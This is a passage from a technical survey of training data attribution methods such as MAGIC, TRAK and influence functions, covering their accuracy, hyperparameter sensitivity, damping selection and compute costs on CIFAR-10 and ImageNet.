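These counts leave out the time for differentiation. Ilyas and Engstrom found that one query took three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on an A100 for CIFAR-10.

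### What MAGIC predicts

Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, then retrained it repeatedly, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training images and keeping everything else fixed. The rank correlation between MAGIC's predicted losses on a test image and the actual losses averaged 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The correlation was 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale those of TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them on the same chart.

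The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 partly reflects a difference in targets. The test measures single-model attribution, while TRAK and EK-FAC estimate average effects across seeds, so the part of each change that is specific to one run lowers their scores. The result shows that MAGIC is very good at single-model attribution, but not that the other methods are equally bad at estimating average effects.

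Ilyas and Engstrom did not test how well MAGIC's scores, averaged over seeds, predict the average model. MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full training set, and its predictions become less accurate as more images are removed. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds and measured an average LDS of 0.91 when they removed 1% of the images and 0.78 when they removed 5%. LDS is usually measured with half the images removed.

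### Why training has to be smooth

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same over the change in weight whose effect it is meant to predict. Suppose that raising an image's weight by 0.01 changes the output by 0.002. The derivative is a good guide if raising the weight by 0.02 changes the output by about 0.004. But if the output changes by −0.3 instead, no score for that image can predict much.

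Standard training often fails this requirement. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training programs, many derivatives came out infinite or useless. They therefore look for variants of the program that are smooth, and check a variant with three training runs. The runs use the original weights, the weights moved a distance h in some direction, and the weights moved 2h. The quantity

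|f(2h) − 2f(h) + f(0)| / h²

is small if the output changes along a nearly straight line.

Finding a smooth variant can take work. A simpler remedy, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then exclude whatever the network learned from its data in those steps. In a run of 2,300 steps, excluding the first 300 leaves out 13% of training, including the period when the parameters typically change fastest.

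MAGIC's requirements are a serious restriction for someone with a classifier already in use. The method needs the original training program, data order and seed, and even when these are available, the program may not be smooth. Retraining with a smooth variant produces a different classifier, and the scores then explain the new classifier instead of the one in use.

### Sharing the backward passes between queries

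The backward calculation starts from the gradient of one query's output, so each query needs its own pass. At 15 minutes per pass, scoring all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take one A100 about 104 days. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for a single query but hardly any longer for more queries, so MAGIC would lose its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. This may happen much sooner, since Park and colleagues reported 20 minutes for TRAK with 20 models, only 5 minutes more than MAGIC needs for one image.

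Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by combining queries in each pass. Differentiation is linear, so a pass that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. For example, if the true scores of three training images are (3, 1, 0) for one query and (1, 2, 2) for another, a single pass on the sum of the two query gradients returns (4, 3, 2).

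To separate the queries, the method estimates each one's scores as a multiple of this result. That multiple depends on the inner product between the query's unknown scores and (4, 3, 2). One pass forwards through training computes these products for all queries at once, an idea that Chen and colleagues credit to Sam Gunn. In the example, the estimates are (2.1, 1.6, 1.0) and (1.9, 1.4, 1.0). After one pass, both queries have the same ranking, which is wrong for the second. Further passes with other mixtures gradually separate them.

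The choice of mixtures matters. MAGE is designed to reproduce all the scores with the smallest squared error, so it favours queries with large scores. SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS, so it rescales the queries to count about equally. The table gives the average LDS for 500 CIFAR-10 queries with 1% of the images removed.

| Choice of mixtures | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 |
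| Random | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| One query per pass, no mixing | 0.22 | 0.34 |

MAGIC runs a separate backward pass for each of the 500 queries and reaches an accuracy of 0.91. SPELL reaches half that accuracy with a fifth of the backward passes, although each backward pass also needs a forward pass. This is clearly better than the alternatives, but it loses much of what made MAGIC attractive. SPELL's accuracy also falls if the number of queries grows while the number of passes stays the same.

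*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme that prepares for any later query or deletion. The preparation takes about log(1/δ)/ε² times as long as training, where ε is the prediction error and δ is the chance of failure. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is roughly 460 times as long, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the stability of training, which Gunn checked on a very small language model.

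### When the formula assumes the wrong optimizer

SGD-influence assumes plain gradient steps, but many networks are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of the next step. Removing an example therefore affects later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a formula, AdamW-influence, that tracks both effects. They trained small networks on MNIST with AdamW, removed an example from one training step, and finished the run. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and actual effects for a fully connected network and a convolutional one (CNN).

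| Learning rate | Fully connected, SGD formula | Fully connected, AdamW formula | CNN, SGD formula | CNN, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Modelling the optimizer used in training helped in every case, and for the CNN at the middle learning rate it raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.51. MAGIC doesn't have the problem of a mismatched optimizer, because its training state already includes the optimizer's averages.

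Most of the remaining error came from treating each step as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training. For examples removed in the last few steps, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error, so users could use them to identify which scores to distrust.

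These correlations are lower than MAGIC's 0.96, but they come from a different test. Deng and colleagues predicted the effect of removing one example from one step, which is far smaller than the effect of removing 500 images from a whole run. They also didn't choose their training programs for smoothness.

### How far back a run can be differentiated

The matrices I − ηH shrink the gap between two runs in directions where the loss curves upwards and widen it where the loss curves downwards. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.045, the gap grows by 0.45% per step, which multiplies it by 1.6 over 100 steps, about 30,000 over 2,300 steps and about 10⁵⁹ over 30,000 steps. Hara and colleagues' error bound for networks reflects this risk, since it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

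Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ran into this problem while studying how training data affects a language model as it learns a skill. They trained models from scratch on a mix of web text and arithmetic, and used MAGIC to score blocks of training text. In an 86-million-parameter model, the backward quantity Δ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. After 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent.

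Capping the size of Δ made all the scores finite but did not make them accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With only 12 retrained models per seed, these values are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues continued training a 152-million-parameter model for 100 steps on new text from each of four checkpoints, and scored only the text used in those steps. The median LDS was 0.86 in one of these 100-step windows and 0.99 in the other three. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint, as TracIn does, scored far lower, with 0.21 and 0.13 on the two windows where they tried it.

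Short windows also worked on the smaller model, so model size doesn't explain the contrast. With 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS on that model was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. With larger batches, windows of 25 steps scored 0.97 or higher. The safe window length therefore depends on the training recipe, and the only way to find it is to retrain some models and check the predictions against them.

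The recipe also has to make Adam smoother without stopping the model from learning. Adam divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero. Adding a constant under the root keeps the slope finite. Without the constant, the scores were not finite. With a constant of 10⁻⁶ they were accurate over short windows, but with 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned arithmetic.

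CIFAR-10 runs seem short enough for MAGIC to work over all or nearly all of the run. A full ImageNet run can take ten times as many steps, and the CIFAR-10 results don't show that MAGIC would still work at that length. Scoring only the last part of such a run would be safer, but it would miss what an image contributed earlier.

Accurate scores for one run may also be poor predictors of the scores for the next. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlations between the scores never exceeded 0.09. Patterns across whole categories of text were more stable. In run after run, worked arithmetic examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Finding out which individual images matter to a training recipe, rather than to one finished classifier, would require averaging MAGIC's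 scores over many runs, with a separate backward pass for each query in each run.

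## Which hyperparameters change the scores, and can they be chosen without retraining?

Every TDA method has hyperparameters, which the user must set before computing any scores. Influence functions need a damping value, TRAK needs a projection dimension, LiSSA needs a number of steps, and all of them need a checkpoint. Most comparisons of methods take these values from the papers that introduced the methods. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the first large study of how much hyperparameters matter.

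### Six methods on three tasks

The study covered TracIn, TRAK, LoGra, and influence functions with three ways of inverting the Hessian. LoGra, which is related to TRAK, compresses each layer's inputs and error signals separately, so it never has to compute the full gradient. The tasks, taken from the *dattri* library, were MNIST digits with a small fully connected network, a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, and WikiText-2 with GPT-2.

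In each experiment, Wang and colleagues varied one or two hyperparameters over a grid around the default values and kept the others fixed. They computed the LDS of every setting from 50 retrained models. Fifty models are enough to detect large effects, but small differences between settings could be noise. The table gives the defaults, which come from the original papers.

| Method | Damping | Projection dimension | Checkpoint | Solver |
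|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, ten models | 0 | 512 (2,048 for text) | Epoch 50 (3 for text) | |
| LoGra | 0.001 | 64² | Epoch 3 | |
| Influence functions, exact inverse for the last layer | 0.00001 | | Epoch 50 | |
| Influence functions, conjugate gradients | 0.01 | | Epoch 50 | 10 iterations |
| Influence functions, LiSSA | 0.001 | | Epoch 50 | 1,000 steps |
| TracIn | | No projection | Last 10 | |

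An epoch is one pass through the training data.

### Damping

Raising the damping from 0.0001 to the default of 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with conjugate gradients. TRAK's default of no damping was a worse choice, at least with a large projection dimension.

The best damping value also depends heavily on the task. The table shows the range of damping values that Wang and colleagues plotted for influence functions on each of six combinations of data, model and projection, and roughly how much the LDS varied over each range.

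| Data and model | Projection dimension | Damping | Approximate LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 512 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | None | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵ | 0 to 0.20 |
| MNIST, small network | 512 | 10⁻² to 1 | 0.12 to 0.26 |
| MNIST, small network | 4,096 | 10⁻⁵ to 1 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Two-class CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 4,096 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ | 0 to 0.25 |
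| Piano music, transformer | 4,096 | 10⁻³ to 1 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

With a projection dimension of 512, the damping ranges for the logistic regression and the small network don't overlap. Damping is added to the curvature, so its effect depends on how large it is relative to the curvature, and a value such as 0.001 may be large for one model and negligible for another. The effect also depends on whether the program averages the training losses or adds them up. With 5,000 examples, a damping of 0.001 on the average is the same as 5 on the sum.

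Damping matters less within a narrow range. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) tested values from 0.005 to 0.1 on small networks trained on MNIST and pictures of clothing. Two of its four methods had nearly constant accuracy over this range, and the accuracy of the other two varied somewhat more.

### The checkpoint and the solver

The choice of checkpoint was one of the most sensitive settings for most methods, although few papers discuss it. Scores computed after 5 epochs had the highest LDS on MNIST but did poorly on the CIFAR-10 task. Wang and colleagues leave open why more training sometimes lowered the LDS. Park and colleagues had found that TRAK improved steadily up to 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, so earlier checkpoints are not always better.

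Damping may explain part of the effect. As a network fits its training images, the loss gradients for those images shrink, and a curvature estimate built from products of those gradients shrinks faster. If the probability p of the correct class rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the factor 1 − p in the gradient falls tenfold and its square falls a hundredfold. A fixed damping value therefore becomes much larger relative to the curvature. An experiment that changes only the checkpoint can't separate this change in relative damping from the effect of what the network learned in the extra epochs.

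The number of solver steps is also tied to damping, because stopping early shrinks the score's components in flat directions. This effect can be strong with LiSSA's defaults, which include a scaling factor of 5 that makes each step a fifth of its unscaled size. In a perfectly flat direction with a damping of 0.001, the exact inverse is 1,000, but 1,000 steps reach only about 181. With no damping, they would reach about 200. Lowering the damping below its default therefore has little effect on LiSSA unless the number of steps also rises, and someone who varies only the damping could wrongly conclude that the method is insensitive to it. Conjugate gradients stop after 10 iterations by default, which also leaves the equation partly solved for most networks.

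### Why larger projections seemed to hurt TRAK

Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS eventually fell as the projection dimension grew, even though a larger projection preserves more of each gradient and so should make TRAK more accurate. Wang and colleagues trace the fall to damping. In their tests, TRAK did poorly with a projection dimension of 8,192 and little damping, but with well-chosen damping that dimension gave a higher LDS than smaller ones. LoGra also became more sensitive to damping as the projection dimension grew.

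A small projection dimension gives some of damping's protection against magnified errors, but it also discards information. For example, gradients might vary in two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.001. If the program compresses each gradient to one number by adding its two components, the compressed curvature is 10.001, and dividing by it can't magnify errors. If the program keeps two numbers, it can recover the exact inverse, which divides by 0.001 in the flat direction and so multiplies any error there by 1,000. Damping of 0.1 would reduce that factor to about 10. Users who raise the projection dimension lose the protection unless they add damping.

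The problem is worst when the projection dimension exceeds the number of training examples. The image tasks in *dattri* have 5,000 training images, so a matrix with 8,192 rows built from their gradients has at least 3,192 zero eigenvalues and can't be inverted without damping.

The theory of Hu and colleagues supports this, since accurate scores need a larger projection dimension when there is less damping. Less damping also loosens their bound on the error from parts of the test gradient that no training gradient shares. The bound contains the terms 1/λ and 1/λ², where λ is the damping, so halving the damping can nearly quadruple it. Offsetting this would take up to sixteen times as many projection dimensions, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of dimensions.

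This explanation is convincing for the small tasks in the study, but nobody has checked it on ImageNet. Larger projections may also stop helping at some point. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) tested TRAK on image-generating models and found that raising the projection dimension from 4,096 to 32,768 made little difference, while damping remained critical.

### What tuning costs

A developer can choose a classifier's settings by comparing accuracy on held-out images, but checking attribution scores requires retraining to measure the effect of training data. Wang and colleagues point out that leave-one-out tests and the LDS may need hundreds or thousands of retrained models, and conclude that an ordinary hyperparameter search takes too much computation to be practical.

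Developers can test every setting against one set of retrained models if the data and training recipe stay the same, so they need to retrain only once. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a study of image-generating models, compared 27 damping values for one method on the same 64 training subsets. Training new models for each value would have taken 27 times as much training. Wang and colleagues also reused retrained models, which came from *dattri*. Excluding that retraining, their sensitivity study took about 100 hours on four A100 graphics processors.

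For a small classifier, even the initial training is quick. At the 17 seconds per model that Ilyas and colleagues reported, one A100 can train 50 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 in about 14 minutes. LDS estimates used for tuning can also be noisier than published ones, since seed noise rarely changes which setting scores best. Vary and colleagues' corrections further reduce the number of retrained models needed.

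After that, the cost of trying another value depends on the hyperparameter:

- For damping, the program can reuse the compressed gradients and the eigenvectors of their curvature matrix, and only has to rescale the components.
- For a smaller projection dimension, it can drop some of the random columns and rescale the rest, but it needs a new matrix inverse.
- For more solver steps, it can continue from where it stopped and save intermediate results.
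- For a different checkpoint, it has to compute all the gradients again.

A rule that needs no retraining is most useful when no suitable bank exists. A new data set, architecture or training recipe needs a new bank, and the best settings on an old bank may not carry over, as the differences between MNIST and CIFAR-10 show. If a model is so large that its developers can afford to train it only once, they can't build a bank at all.

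### A rule for damping

Wang and colleagues propose such a rule for the damping λ. For each query, it computes

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃)

where

tₖ = ∇fᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F ∇f

Here ∇f is the gradient of the model output on the query. F is a curvature matrix, the average over training images of each loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Computing ∇f and F requires no retraining. For each candidate λ, the user averages ξ over a set of test images, then picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

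The formula is easier to interpret along the eigenvectors of F. If μⱼ is the curvature in direction j and cⱼ is the query gradient's component in that direction, then

tₖ = Σ μⱼ cⱼ² / (μⱼ + λ)ᵏ

The term t₂ is proportional to the variance of the method's predictions across random training subsets, and each direction contributes a share of that variance. If the damped curvatures μⱼ + λ are weighted by these shares, ξ² equals their harmonic mean divided by their ordinary mean. This ratio is small when the damped curvatures differ widely and close to 1 when they are nearly equal. Increasing λ makes them more equal in relative terms, so ξ tends to rise towards 1.

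Suppose there are two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and that cⱼ² equals μⱼ in each.

| Damping | ξ | Share of prediction variance from the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04% |

The rule picks a damping of 0.02, which greatly reduces the flat direction's contribution without removing it.

Wang and colleagues derive the rule by replacing the rank correlation in the LDS with a Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size, which they can differentiate with respect to λ. They prove that this correlation rises with λ whenever ξ is smaller than a second number, ω. That number also lies between 0 and 1 when the predictions are positively correlated with the true outputs, but it depends on the outputs of retrained models. The rule in effect replaces ω with 0.5.

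Wang and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked in all their experiments, not because theory requires that value, and they report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well. The choice matters little because ξ changes quickly with λ in this region, so these thresholds select similar damping values. The proof gives only a sufficient condition, so once ξ exceeds ω, the correlation may have peaked or may still be rising.

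Wang and colleagues tested the rule on the six combinations of data, model and projection in the damping table, using both influence functions and TRAK. The selected damping generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many cases came close to the best LDS on the curve. They show these results in charts and don't give an average shortfall from the best LDS. None of the fixed percentiles of the eigenvalues of F that they tried worked consistently as the damping value. The LDS curve had a similar shape for subsets holding 25%, 50% and 75% of the data, which suggests that the rule doesn't depend much on subset size.

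The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the average training gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues also prove that a little damping is better than none, but only under stronger assumptions. The query's gradient must be distributed over the eigenvectors much like the training gradients, and the average effects of the training examples must be a linear combination of the columns of the gradient matrix. The second assumption will usually fail when the projection dimension is far below the number of training examples, as it was for TRAK on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't always hold, so the main reason to trust the rule is the experiments, none of which used a data set as large as ImageNet.

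The rule is only for choosing the damping. Reapplying it after changing the projection dimension removes the main risk of making the projection larger. It can't be used to choose the checkpoint, which was among the most sensitive settings.

### Learning a weight for each layer

Another choice is which layers to use. Many studies compute scores from the last layer alone, and others give all layers the same weight. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* describes a way to learn the weights without retraining the classifier. A gradient-based score is a sum of contributions from groups of parameters, usually one group per layer, so the method multiplies each contribution aⱼ by a weight wⱼ:

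score of i = Σ wⱼ aⱼ

It chooses non-negative weights that maximize

(average of the k highest scores) / √(sum of all squared scores)

averaged over a set of queries, where k is a number the user chooses. The calculation updates the list of highest-scoring examples whenever the weights change.

The reasoning is that most training images have almost no influence on a given query, so their scores are mostly noise. The denominator measures this noise, and the numerator measures how far the likely influential images stand out from it. If each layer's contribution is the true influence times a sensitivity αⱼ, plus independent noise with variance σⱼ², the best weight is proportional to αⱼ/σⱼ². For two equally sensitive layers with noise variances of 1 and 4, equal weights give a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.8, while using only the less noisy layer gives 1.0. A noisy layer can therefore make the scores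 worse even if it contains useful information, but weighting the layers by the formula, at 1 and 0.25, raises the ratio to 1.25.

The classifier experiments used a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, an attention-based image network, both trained on 50,000 ImageNet images. Another 1,000 images were used as queries to learn the weights, and 1,000 validation images were used to measure the LDS on 100 training subsets. In a separate test, the networks were trained with 10% of the labels changed, and the AUC measured how well self-influence identified the wrong labels.

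| Method and network | LDS, equal weights | LDS, learned weights | AUC, equal weights | AUC, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, ResNet-18 | 0.114 | 0.239 | 0.544 | 0.615 |
| TRAK, ResNet-18 | 0.169 | 0.233 | 0.597 | 0.677 |
| TracIn, ViT-B/16 | 0.097 | 0.176 | 0.713 | 0.836 |
| TRAK, ViT-B/16 | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.801 | 0.835 |

The 95% margins on the LDS are about 0.01, so most of the gains are clear. TracIn here is only the dot product of compressed gradients from the final checkpoint. With learned weights, its LDS was at least as high as that of weighted TRAK. This suggests that on these networks, choosing the right layers can make up for much of what the inverse matrix adds to TRAK's LDS. Weighted TRAK was better at finding wrong labels on the ResNet, though, with an AUC of 0.677 against 0.615. These LDS values aren't comparable with TRAK's in the 2023 ImageNet test, which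 used the full training set and 100 models.

Learning the weights takes less than a minute once the program has computed each layer's contributions, but the method adds its own hyperparameters. The search covered ten values of k, ten strengths of a penalty on the weights and, for TRAK, five damping values. The label test also needed a normalization, which worked best with the top 10 scores for the ResNet and the top 100 for the ViT. If the search used the same queries as the final test, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

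With a poor choice of k, learned weights can give worse scores than equal weights. On one data set of generated images, TracIn's LDS fell from 0.093 with equal weights to 0.062 with learned weights and k = 100, probably because many of the top 100 examples had no real influence. Errors in the initial ranking also affect the learned weights. The objective can't be used to detect when the highest-scoring images are the wrong ones, so checking a choice of k still requires retrained models.

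## What does attribution cost for a large image classifier?

The work of attribution consists of training models, computing gradients over the training set, storing the results, and processing each new query. The share of each step varies widely among the main methods, so the most efficient choice depends on the number of queries and on which models already exist.

| Method | Models trained | Gradients over the training set | Storage | Work per query |
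|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | One per image and seed | None | All the models | One prediction from each model |
| Random subsets and datamodels | Thousands or more | None | All the models, and lists of their training images | One prediction from each model, plus a regression for datamodels |
| Influence functions with LiSSA | One | One pass per query | One model | Often thousands of solver steps |
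| Influence functions with EK-FAC | One | One pass to fit the curvature, then one per batch of queries | One model and its curvature factors | One gradient and n dot products |
| TracIn and SOURCE | One | One pass per checkpoint | Several checkpoints | One gradient per checkpoint and n dot products for each |
| TRAK | Ten to 100 | One pass per model | A compressed gradient per image and model | One gradient per model and n dot products for each |
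| MAGIC | One | None | Some saved training states | A backward pass lasting three to five trainings |

Here n is the number of training images. EK-FAC goes through the training images again for every batch of queries because full gradients take too much space to store. According to *LoRIF*, the researchers who scaled EK-FAC to large language models compressed the query gradients so that each pass over the training data could serve more queries.

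### An ImageNet budget

A ResNet-18 gradient has 11.7 million entries and takes up 47 MB at four bytes per entry. The gradients of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images take up about 60 TB. Compressing each gradient to 20,480 numbers reduces this to 105 GB per model, or about 1 TB for an attribution ensemble of ten models.

According to Park and colleagues' 2023 timings for TRAK, one A100 GPU takes about 17.5 minutes to train each model for 15 passes over half of ImageNet. Computing and compressing that model's gradients takes another 11.7 minutes.

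| Task | Amount | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Train the ensemble | 10 models | 2.9 |
| Compute and compress the gradients | 12.8 million gradients | 2.0 |
| Score all the test images | 50,000 queries | Under 1 |
| Retrain for an LDS test | 100 subsets with 5 seeds each | 146 |

The scoring time is based on the assumption that the chip reaches half its rated speed for 32-bit arithmetic. Storing all the scores takes 256 GB, but storing only the 1,000 largest per query, with their positions, takes 0.4 GB.

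Testing the scores takes about 30 times as long as training the ensemble and computing its gradients. Even if Vary and colleagues' noise correction saved as much on ImageNet as on smaller tasks, the test would take 28 to 70 hours. Faster chips would shorten all these times without changing the proportions much.

Attribution takes far more GPU time for larger classifiers. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports 2.6 hours on one A100 for a single pass through ImageNet with a ViT-B. At that speed, training for 15 passes over half the images takes 19.5 hours, an ensemble of ten takes 195 hours, and the 500 training runs for the LDS test take more than a year. Vision transformers usually need many more than 15 passes, so a realistic total would be several times higher.

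### One query or fifty thousand

Suppose a ResNet-18 takes 35 minutes to train on all of ImageNet and half as long to train on half of it. The table compares the total A100 hours needed for one query with the total for the whole test set.

| Method | One query | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 1.8 to 2.9 | 88,000 to 146,000 |
| TRAK with ten models | 4.9 | About 6 |
| Datamodels from 30,000 models | 8,750 | 8,750 |
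| Leave-one-out retraining, one seed | 750,000 | 750,000 |

The MAGIC figures assume the same ratio of backward-pass time to training time as on CIFAR-10. The datamodel figures leave out the regressions.

For one query on an existing classifier, the method that takes the least compute is to calculate each training image's gradient, take its dot product with the query's gradient, and discard the training gradient. This takes minutes and almost no storage, but scores from a single model are usually poor. MAGIC predicts a particular run much better, if the run's training program is smooth enough. By the second or third query, TRAK with ten models takes less time in total than MAGIC, and for 50,000 queries it takes by far the least compute of the four methods in the table.

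Once the compressed gradients exist, most of the time for a query is spent reading them. In a language-model test in *LoRIF*, scoring 1,000 queries against 233,000 training texts took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. At 3 GB per second, reading the 1 TB of compressed gradients for ten ImageNet models takes about six minutes, whether there is one query or a thousand, so it is faster to collect queries and score them together.

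*LoRIF* also reduces the amount of data to read. It arranges each layer's compressed gradient as a matrix and approximates the matrix by the product of two vectors. For a 64 by 64 matrix, this replaces 4,096 numbers with 128. In the test, the total time fell from 211 to 11 seconds, and a cheaper approximation of the curvature reduced it to 7. The vectors lose some information, but their smaller size allows a larger projection dimension, which in some cases more than made up for the loss. For the language models, *LoRIF* needed 2.3 to 20 times less storage at comparable attribution quality.

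### Ensembles from fewer trained models

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) keep it on after training, so one trained network provides many slightly different ones for an attribution ensemble. They tested this with TRAK on a ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs. An ensemble of five networks, each used with many dropout patterns, had a higher LDS than an ensemble of 25 separately trained networks, so the method saved 80% of the training without losing accuracy.

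Each dropout pattern still needs its own pass over the training images. Deng and colleagues found that TRAK can take its gradients from the intact networks and use dropout only for the factor 1 − p, which doesn't require gradients. This roughly halved the time TRAK takes after training, with similar accuracy.

In the ImageNet budget, two trained models with five dropout patterns each would take 2.5 hours instead of 4.9, even with a full gradient pass for every pattern. But a standard ResNet-18 has no dropout layers. Deng and colleagues added them after every convolution in their ResNet-9, so anyone who follows their method exactly has to train a different classifier.

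For transformers, they fine-tuned LoRA adapters (small add-on matrices) on different halves of the data. On piano music, one base model with three adapters matched the LDS of five separate models, with 78% less training time and 61% less time after training. They didn't try this on image classifiers.

### Faster gradient compression

Multiplying a gradient of several million numbers by a dense random matrix can take longer than computing the gradient. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) tests quicker ways to compress the gradient. A sparse projection adds each entry of the gradient, with a random sign, to one random position in the output, so the amount of arithmetic doesn't grow with the projection dimension. An even simpler method, a random mask, keeps a random selection of entries and ignores the rest. GraSS combines the two by selecting some entries and then projecting them.

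The table shows TRAK's results for the same kind of cats-and-dogs task with a ResNet-9, which has 4.8 million parameters. Every method compresses the gradients to 8,192 numbers. The baseline is a fast structured projection.

| Compression | LDS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Structured projection | 0.475 | 81.9 |
| Sparse projection | 0.475 | 17.5 |
| GraSS, 32,768 random entries | 0.455 | 0.40 |
| GraSS, 32,768 chosen entries | 0.458 | 0.29 |
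| Random mask | 0.424 | 0.13 |

GraSS loses about 4% of the LDS and compresses the gradients more than 200 times as fast as the baseline. The random mask loses 11% of the LDS, although it keeps fewer than one gradient entry in 500. Choosing the entries instead requires a separate optimization beforehand to find those that best preserve the dot products between gradients, and it gained very little here.

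The drop in LDS depends heavily on the network. On a transformer trained on piano music, the random mask had an LDS of 0.147, GraSS with random entries had 0.341, and the structured projection had 0.401. Using a mask on an ImageNet classifier without testing it first would be risky.

Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, went further and kept only 64 random entries of each gradient. They trained a ResNet-9 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, then removed the 35% with the highest influence on test performance and retrained. Test accuracy fell from 78.8% to 62.3%. It fell to 63.3% when they chose the images using a dense random projection to 64 numbers, and to 74.1% when they removed images at random. The test set had 256 images, so the one-point gap between the two compression methods is less than three images. The experiment also measured influence on the whole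 test set, where errors on individual queries partly cancel, so it doesn't show that 64 entries are enough to explain one prediction.

All of these methods still have to compute the gradients, as Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri acknowledge. On a language model with eight billion parameters, a version of GraSS for linear layers compressed about 160% more text per second than LoGra, but computing, compressing and saving the gradients was only about 17% faster overall. In the ImageNet budget, even instant compression would save less than two of the 4.9 hours.

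### Moving work out of the query

*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) compresses and saves each example's gradient during training, along with the curvature statistics, so it needs no separate gradient pass. This made fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter language model take 2.6% longer, compared with 10.7% for the fastest setting of LogIX, an existing program that can also record gradients during training. On a transformer small enough to retrain, Traceprop and LogIX had almost the same LDS, at 0.641 and 0.639.

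With the same overhead on ImageNet, recording gradients would add about five minutes to the training of ten models, instead of the two hours of gradient passes. That is probably too optimistic, because the language-model experiments trained only LoRA adapters, whereas training a ResNet-18 updates all its parameters, and the overhead rose to 11.3% for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. TRAK also trains each model on half the images, so each run would record gradients for only that half.

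Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, remove gradients from the query step. Starting from the trained network, they raise a training example's weight slightly, take a series of gradient steps and store the change in the parameters. They then do the same with the weight slightly lowered. To score a query, they run it through the network with each set of shifted parameters and divide the difference in output by the difference in weight. With enough steps, the result approaches the usual damped influence function.

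On a digit classifier with 110,000 parameters, the method had an LDS of 0.49, matching or beating the other methods compared. Accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps per example. But the method would be a poor way to score every ImageNet image. The stored parameter shifts would take up 120 TB, twice as much as the full gradients. Each query would need 2.56 million forward passes, nearly as much computation as 1.28 million gradients. With batches of 512, raising the weights would take 256 million gradient steps, equal to about 6,800 ordinary 15-pass training runs, and lowering them would take as many again.

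The method makes more sense for a few large contributors than for individual images. If 100 organizations supplied the training data, a developer could store two parameter shifts for each of them in 9.4 GB and use 200 forward passes to divide the credit for a prediction among them. Ma and Nyarko have in mind paying contributors according to this credit.

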